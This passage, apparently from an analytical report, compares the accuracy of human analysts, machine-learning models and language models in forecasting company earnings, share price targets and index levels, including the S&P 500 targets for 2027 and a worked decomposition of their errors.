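Campbell and colleagues also found that the best model's advantage had narrowed in recent years. In *Behavioral Machine Learning?* (2023), Frank, Gao and Yang's machine-learning forecasts had a squared error 7% lower than analysts' over 1986 to 2019, but analysts were more accurate after 2013. Frank and colleagues think analysts had started using machine learning themselves, helped by scikit-learn, a free software library that had its first stable release in 2012.

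To test this, they looked up analysts' education and compared 173 with technical degrees with 685 others. They regressed each forecast error on the revision that came before it:

actual EPS − forecast = a + γ × (forecast − previous forecast)

Suppose analysts raise a forecast from $5.00 to $5.20. If the company typically earns $5.30, they have underreacted and γ is positive. If it typically earns $5.10, they have overreacted and γ is negative. Before 2013, technically trained analysts had a γ near zero and the others underreacted. Afterwards, the technically trained analysts shifted sharply towards overreaction, while the others changed little.

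This is indirect evidence, since nobody observed which software the analysts used. It does fit what the machines did, because they also overreacted, strongly at two years and hardly at all at one. Frank and colleagues argue that such errors can result from sensible statistics. Reported earnings are a noisy signal of a company's true earning power, and a model with limited data does better if it reduces its coefficients towards zero. If ρ is the persistence of earning power, S its variance, N the variance of the noise (which doesn't persist) and λ the strength of the reduction, then

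γ = [(1 − ρ²) × λ − ρ² × N] ÷ [(1 − ρ²) × S + (1 + ρ²) × N]

Noise makes γ more negative because the model treats some of it as real changes. Reducing the coefficients raises γ. With ρ = 0.9, S = 1 and N = 0.5, γ is −0.37 when λ is zero and −0.28 when λ is 0.5.

The formula assumes that the forecaster uses only the latest signal. With known coefficients, a forecaster who also made the best use of earlier signals would have a γ of zero, so the errors can't be called fully rational. Still, a forecast can be more accurate than the consensus and have predictable errors. Researchers should therefore be careful about using a model's forecast as an unbiased standard for measuring analysts' bias.

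#### Combining the two

Averaging a separate model's forecast with the consensus should also help if correction models work because they keep what analysts know. Ball and Ghysels (2018) tested this using regressions that mix daily, monthly and quarterly data, so their forecasts could respond to news between quarterly reports. They forecast earnings a quarter or less ahead. Their models did better than analysts for smaller companies and for companies whose analysts disagreed. Combining the two forecasts was consistently more accurate than using the analysts' forecasts alone.

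These results agree well with Campbell and colleagues' study. In both, the gains are largest among small companies, and the best forecast includes the consensus. For a large company, the consensus alone is close to the best available forecast.

### Language models

In 2024, Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev gave GPT-4 the balance sheets and income statements of companies, with names and dates removed, and asked whether earnings would rise or fall the next year. GPT-4 was correct about 60% of the time, compared with about 53% for analysts. It did about as well as a neural network trained for the task.

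The comparison has some weaknesses. Analysts forecast a number, and reducing it to "up" or "down" discards most of the information in it. This also penalises their optimism heavily, since they predict a rise for most companies. Removing company names may not stop a model from using memorised outcomes, because exact sales and debt figures can identify a company almost as well. The researchers tested for this and concluded that memorisation didn't explain their result, but such tests can't fully rule it out.

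Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, asked 13 open-weight language models, five of them adapted for finance, for actual EPS forecasts. They used 45,964 quarterly filings by American companies from 2001 to 2024. Each model read the managers' discussion of the quarter, typically about 6,500 words long. In the main earnings test, it also received the company's rank on measures such as revenue and debt, along with a summary of analysts' forecasts, then predicted the next quarter's EPS.

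For each filing, Wang and colleagues compared the model's error with the median error of the individual analysts. A forecaster as good as a typical analyst would have the smaller error about half the time, but the strongest models did so 40% to 43% of the time. They beat the best analyst in 22% to 25% of cases. This is a modest result, because a forecaster competing with three analysts of equal ability would beat all three in 25% of cases.

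The models lost even though they had newer information than the analysts, who had made their forecasts before the filing. The sample may also overlap with the models' training data, which could include the reported earnings. Wang and colleagues hid names and dates in a separate test of stock returns, where one model's results became only slightly worse, but they did not do this in the earnings test. Because both factors would favour the models, their loss is fairly strong evidence against them.

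This is much weaker evidence about language models in general. The 13 models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which made them far smaller than the leading commercial models. They also weren't trained to forecast earnings, whereas the models in Campbell and colleagues' study learned from analysts' past errors.

In another version of the test, the language models started from the consensus and chose an adjustment of up to $3 in either direction. Only one of the 13 models beat the median analyst more than half the time, at a rate of 52.5%. Wang and colleagues report that this version raised the average absolute error by 10.8, which seems to contradict the finding that correcting the consensus works best.

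The figure is hard to believe, however. If it is in dollars per share, an adjustment of at most $3 can't produce such an increase unless the consensus was at least $7.80 less accurate, on average, than the models' own forecasts. A few companies with extremely high EPS, or a mismatch in how the data adjust for share splits, could have distorted the average. The win rates are more reliable because no single company can affect them much. They changed by only about one percentage point between the two versions, which could be due to chance.

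### When the economy changes suddenly

A fitted model relies on the future resembling its training data. This is least likely at the start of a crisis, when analysts can call a company and ask how many of its factories are still open. *The Human Edge Beyond Algorithms* (Ye, 2025) compared analysts with machine-learning models in 47 countries during more than 200 economic shocks, including the pandemic, the 2008 financial crisis and Argentina's 2001 default.

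Ye divides the difference between the two forecasts into soft information, bias and noise. Soft information is what analysts know that the public data don't contain. Bias is their systematic error, and noise is the random variation in their judgments. In a simple version, where analysts use their soft information correctly and the three parts are unrelated, they beat the model if

variance of soft information > bias² + variance of noise

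Suppose soft information typically moves a forecast by 30 cents, analysts are 10 cents too high on average, and their noise has a standard deviation of 20 cents. The squared effect of soft information is 0.09, and the analysts' squared bias plus noise variance is 0.05, so the analysts are more accurate than the model. If their bias grows to 20 cents and their noise to 25, the second figure rises to 0.10 and the model becomes more accurate, although the analysts know as much as before.

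Ye found a similar sequence in the data. At the start of a shock, analysts forecast near-term earnings significantly more accurately than the models did. As the shock continued, the analysts' forecasts became more biased and noisier, and their lead shrank. In the pandemic, the models eventually overtook the analysts, who had become too pessimistic. The December 2020 consensus for the S&P 500's 2021 earnings, which was 19% too low, fits this pattern. Ye's draft is preliminary, so the size of these effects may change.

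Soft information mattered most in emerging markets, where companies disclose less and a model has less to learn from. But bias and noise also grew faster there as a shock went on. *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (2021) found a similar division in forecasts of stock returns. People did better where institutional knowledge was crucial, as with companies in financial distress, while the machine did better where information was plentiful and easy to get.

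Analysts don't always have the advantage in a crisis. NBER's *Are There Predictable Errors in Investor Expectations?* compares a machine-learning model with survey forecasts of earnings and returns. During the 2008 crisis, the surveyed forecasters mostly extended recent trends, while the model used measures of credit risk and government bond markets that had moved sharply before earnings fell.

The two findings are compatible, because a credit crisis gives warning signs in data that go back decades, while the pandemic had no close precedent in any model's training data. Analysts' conversations with managers also help more in forecasting one company's next quarter than in forecasting the whole market's earnings. A model is therefore most likely to beat the consensus in a crisis that resembles an earlier one, and least likely to in the first weeks of a new kind of shock.

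## Price targets from analysts and strategists

A price target is a forecast of a share price or index level on a future date, usually twelve months ahead or at the end of the next calendar year. Analysts set targets for single companies, and banks' strategists set them for whole indices such as the S&P 500. Because targets are price forecasts, they should be compared with a forecast of no change or of growth at the past average rate.

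### Earnings times a multiple

American rules require analysts to explain how they reach a target. Ben-David and Chinco (2024), in *Expected EPS × Trailing P/E*, read the explanations in 513 reports on large companies. Most analysts had multiplied a forecast of earnings per share (EPS) by the share's recent price-earnings ratio. In December 2019, for example, a JPMorgan analyst expected the retailer Home Depot to earn $11.50 a share in 2021. The share's three-year average price-earnings ratio was about 21, so the analyst set a target of $241 for December 2020.

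An analyst who sets a price target using the current price-earnings multiple is making a no-change forecast of that multiple, so the target equals today's price increased by the expected growth in earnings. The target therefore moves with the current price and predicts a rise whenever the analyst expects earnings to grow. Ben-David and Chinco find that past multiples explain 91% of the variation in targets, which shows how analysts set them but does not measure the targets' accuracy.

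The method's weakness is that investors also know about the expected growth, so today's multiple may be high because of it and could fall once the earnings arrive.

### Morgan Stanley's target for 2027

On 16 November 2026, Morgan Stanley forecast that the S&P 500 would end 2027 at 8,700. According to 陳, the bank expects the index's earnings per share to rise 13.8%, from $369 in 2026 to $420 in 2027. The target is 20.7 times forecast 2027 earnings per share.

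The rest of the predicted gain has to come from a change in the multiple, and the size of that change depends on the index's current level. The target implied a gain of 15% when the bank published it. *Stock market correction?* (Ma, 2026) reports that the target implied a gain of 26% after a sell-off later that week. The table splits the gain on three dates, using index levels calculated from the published percentages.

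| Date | S&P 500 | Gain to 8,700 | From earnings | From the multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November | about 7,570 | 15% | 13.8% | 1.0% |
| 20 November | about 6,900 | 26% | 13.8% | 10.8% |
| 4 December | about 7,300 | 19% | 13.8% | 4.7% |

The two parts multiply, so on 4 December 1.138 × 1.047 gives 1.19. At first, almost all of the gain Morgan Stanley predicted came from earnings growth. Four days later, with the target unchanged, over 40% of the predicted gain depended on investors paying a higher multiple.

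Banks disagree more about the multiple than about earnings. In Ro's list of targets, Bank of America also expects EPS of $420 but has a target of 7,800, which is 18.6 times earnings. Société Générale expects only $400 but has a target of 8,500, a multiple of 21.3. JPMorgan assumes a multiple of 19 for its target of 8,200, so it expects earnings to grow by about 17% and the multiple to fall slightly from today's level.

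### Targets for single stocks

Bradshaw, Brown and Huang (2013), in *Do sell-side analysts exhibit differential target price forecasting ability?*, examined twelve-month targets from 2000 to 2009. The targets implied returns that were 15 percentage points too high on average, and the average absolute error was 45%. Some analysts were consistently better than others, but the differences were too small to matter much.

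A no-change forecast would probably have done at least as well. If a typical stock's monthly return has a standard deviation of 15%, as in the earlier examples, the standard deviation of its annual return is about 52%. A no-change forecast would then miss by about 41% on average.

Only 38% of shares were at or above their targets after twelve months, but 64% reached them at some point during the year. The higher figure isn't evidence of skill. In a random walk without drift, a price is twice as likely to touch a higher level during the year as to finish above it, because after touching the level it is equally likely to end on either side. At that ratio, 76% of the targets should have been reached.

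*Target Price Accuracy* (Bilinski, Lyssimachou and Walker, 2012) is more positive about analysts. Across 16 countries from 2002 to 2009, their average error was almost identical, at 44.7%, but this was 9.8% lower than the error from assuming that each share would repeat its previous year's return. That assumption is a very weak benchmark because, if yearly returns are unrelated and average close to zero, it doubles the mean squared error of a no-change forecast. The no-change forecast's typical error would then be about 29% lower, a much bigger improvement than the analysts' 9.8%.

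*Accuracy of European Stock Target Prices* (2021) used a better benchmark, today's price increased at the share's past average rate. It covers 50 large companies from 2004 to 2019 and finds that neither the consensus target nor the benchmark had any real predictive power. The test was severe because a week's change in the target had to match a week's change in the price a year later, so a target could fail and still be useful over a full year.

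More recent targets also look too high. Market Index (2026) compared the April 2026 prices of 217 Australian shares with the consensus targets of a year earlier. It found that 52.5% were more than 10% below target and 28.1% were more than 10% above.

### An AI analyst

In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, Cao, Jiang, Wang and Yang built an "AI analyst" to compete with human analysts' twelve-month targets. It averaged the predictions of three machine-learning models, which used company accounts, past returns, economic data and the wording of company filings. For each analyst's target, the AI made a matching forecast from public information available the day before, without seeing any analyst's forecast.

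An AI model came closer than human analysts to the eventual price in about 56% of some 820,000 comparisons from 2001 to 2018. The analysts were closer in 26% of comparisons in 2001 and 52% in 2010. The few analysts who had been in the more accurate half in each of the previous five years did as well as the AI.

Much of the AI's lead came from the analysts' bias. When the researchers used machine learning to predict and remove that bias, the analysts' corrected forecasts won 48.2% of the time, closing about 69% of the gap.

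A forecast that beats analysts 56% of the time may not be much better than a forecast of no change. A no-change forecast is closer than a target to the final price whenever the share gains less than half of what the target implies. In Bradshaw, Brown and Huang's data, 62% of shares finished below their targets. If targets are typically 20% above the current price, perhaps 9% of shares would finish between the halfway point and the target. The no-change forecast would then be closer about 53% of the time.

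The AI's forecasts did contain some information that a no-change forecast lacks. Buying the shares on which its forecasts were more optimistic than analysts', and selling the others short, earned 0.75% to 1.14% a month after adjusting for standard risk factors.

As with earnings, the best forecast drew on the analysts' forecasts without adopting them unchanged. Adding them to the AI's inputs produced a combined model that beat the AI alone in 55.8% of cases. The combined model also avoided 76% of the analysts' extreme errors and 32% of the AI's.

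### Professional forecasts of whole indices

The German economist Markus Spiwoks has spent two decades comparing professional market forecasts with a forecast of no change. Two of his early studies covered monthly surveys from 1994 to 2004 for six indices in the United States, Germany, Britain, France, Italy and Japan. Almost every series of forecasts had larger errors than the no-change forecast, and the forecasts matched prices on the day they were made more closely than prices on the target date.

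In *Sticky Stock Market Analysts*, Filiz, Judek, Spiwoks and colleagues (2021) examined 2,761 forecasts that banks gave to two German newspapers between 1992 and 2020. For Germany's DAX and the Dow Jones average, the forecasts were not significantly better or worse than a forecast of no change at either six or twelve months. For the Euro Stoxx 50, an index of large eurozone companies, they were significantly worse at six months and nearly so at twelve. The Euro Stoxx evidence is weaker than it looks because the 270 six-month forecasts cover only 17 dates, and the same unexpected market movements affect all the forecasts for a given date.

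Following the current price is not a fault in itself, since a no-change forecast does exactly that.

Filiz and colleagues also criticise the banks for being too cautious, because their forecasts varied much less than the market did, and advise forecasters to be "more courageous". This advice is probably wrong, because a forecast should vary less than the outcome when most of the outcome is unpredictable. Their main evidence is that a line fitted to forecasts and outcomes had a slope close to zero instead of one. But the reported figures match a regression of forecasts on outcomes, where even an ideal forecast has a slope equal to its R², which is tiny for stock returns.

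### Skill or drift?

The published version, *Sticky Stock Market Analysts* (2021), lists the banks' average forecast and the outcome for every year. The table below, calculated from those figures, compares the average twelve-month forecast with a forecast of no change and with a constant forecast, which is the forecasters' average prediction for that index repeated every year. The last three columns are root mean squared errors in percentage points.

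| Index | Average forecast | Average outcome | Forecasters | No change | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAX, 1993–2020 | +8.7% | +10.9% | 23.1 | 25.4 | 23.1 |
| Dow Jones, 2005–2020 | +5.9% | +7.8% | 14.6 | 16.1 | 14.2 |
| Euro Stoxx 50, 2003–2020 | +8.1% | +3.8% | 16.7 | 17.0 | 17.1 |

The average forecast beat a no-change forecast by a clear margin for the DAX and the Dow, which rose strongly. The DAX includes dividends, which adds to its growth. For the Euro Stoxx 50, which rose much less, the two forecasts were nearly equally accurate. Even for the DAX, 28 years are too few for the advantage to be statistically significant.

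The constant did about as well as the forecasters on all three indices. So the forecasters benefited from knowing that share prices tend to rise, but varying their forecasts from year to year added almost nothing to their accuracy.

The constant has an unfair advantage because nobody knew the forecasters' average in advance. A benchmark that uses only data available at the time is the DAX's average growth from 1993 up to each forecast date. From 2003 to 2020, its error was 19.5 points, against 17.8 for the forecasters and 21.9 for a forecast of no change. The forecasters' lower error is weak evidence of skill, because about 60% of their advantage in squared error came from 2003 alone. After the DAX had lost 44% in 2002, they predicted a rise of 36%, and it rose 37%. Across all 28 years, the correlation between forecast and outcome was 0.14, but it was slightly negative when 2003 was excluded.

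The DAX forecasters predicted a rise in 27 of the 28 years. They got the direction right in 22 years, compared with 21 for a rule of always predicting a rise. The difference came from 2000, when they correctly predicted a fall.

### Wall Street's year-end targets

American strategists' consensus forecast for the S&P 500 has been a gain for every year from 2000 on, averaging about 8.8% (Sommer, 2024, *Why Wall Street Is Making Irrelevant Market Predictions Again*). That is close to the index's long-run growth of about 7% a year.

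Whether strategists' forecast beats a forecast of no change in a given year depends almost entirely on whether the market rises. For 2018, strategists predicted a gain of 8% and the index fell 6%, according to Bloomberg's *Year to Forget for S&P 500 Strategists Who Missed by 400 Points*. Their forecast missed by 14 percentage points, while a forecast of no change would have missed by 6. For 2025, the median target implied a gain of 12%, and the index was up 16% by the end of November, according to Avantis Investors. At that point the strategists' forecast was off by 4 points and a forecast of no change was off by 16. A constant forecast of 8.8% would have missed by about 15 points in 2018 and by about 7 in 2025 through November.

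In bad years, even the lowest targets tend to be too high. Yahoo Finance's *Wall Street's 2022 Stock Market Forecasts Were Way Off* (2022) lists year-end targets for the S&P 500 with a median of 4,825 and a low of 4,400. The index closed at 3,829 three trading days before the end of the year.

Summaries of the strategists' record conflict. Nationwide (2024) finds that they underestimated the S&P 500's return in 13 of 16 years, with an average miss of about 10%. But that period began just after the 2008 crash, and the market rose for most of it. Barchart instead covers index forecasts made by adding up analysts' targets for the companies in the index. Over 20 years, those forecasts were too high 65% of the time and by 7% on average, which fits the optimism in single-stock targets.

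The way researchers measure errors can also make forecasters look too optimistic. Business Recorder (2014) reports that median forecasts for the DAX had been 12% above the actual close on average since 1997. The newspaper forecasts were also too high on this measure, by about 6% from 1997 to 2013. Yet over the same years the banks predicted average growth of 9.4%, less than the 11.0% the DAX averaged. The two results differ because dividing by the closing price exaggerates errors in a crash. The average forecast for 2002 was double the actual close, an error of 100%, whereas a forecast that is too low always misses by less than 100%.

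Strategists also revise their targets during the year, usually in the direction the market has just moved. *Wall Street strategists chase S&P 500 like few times in history* (Semenova, 2025) reports that strategists were rushing to raise their targets in September 2025, when the average was still nearly 3% below the S&P 500. A fair test has to use the targets they published before the year began.

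### 2026 and 2027

Multiplying earnings by an unchanged multiple has been a poor way to forecast stock prices in 2026. Société Générale's strategists, whom Ro quotes, noted in late November that the S&P 500 was up about 7% for the year although earnings had grown 35%. The multiple had therefore fallen by about a fifth. A strategist who had known the earnings growth in advance and assumed an unchanged multiple would have predicted a 35% gain. The 15% growth that analysts expected in December 2025 was a much worse earnings forecast, but using it would have given a better price forecast.

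The index was up about 7% for the year in late November. Against that figure, a forecast of 15% was 8 points too high, a forecast of no change was 7 points too low, and the strategists' usual 8.8% was within 2 points. These errors could still change considerably, because the year is not over and the index moved by several per cent in single weeks of November.

BNN Bloomberg's *Major brokerages see S&P 500 index extending gains in 2027* (2026) lists eleven targets for the end of 2027. They average about 8,591, which was 17% above the index at the time of publication, and all eleven were above it. Ro's list has a wider range, from 7,800 to 9,000, or gains of 7% to 23% from the close on 4 December.

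A predicted gain of 17% is about twice the usual forecast, partly because the index fell after some banks had set their targets. The DAX record gives little reason to expect an unusually good year after such a high forecast. In the six years when the average forecast implied a gain of more than 11%, the index rose by 12.4% on average, only slightly more than its overall average of 10.9%. Outcomes in those years ranged from a fall of 44% to a rise of 47%.
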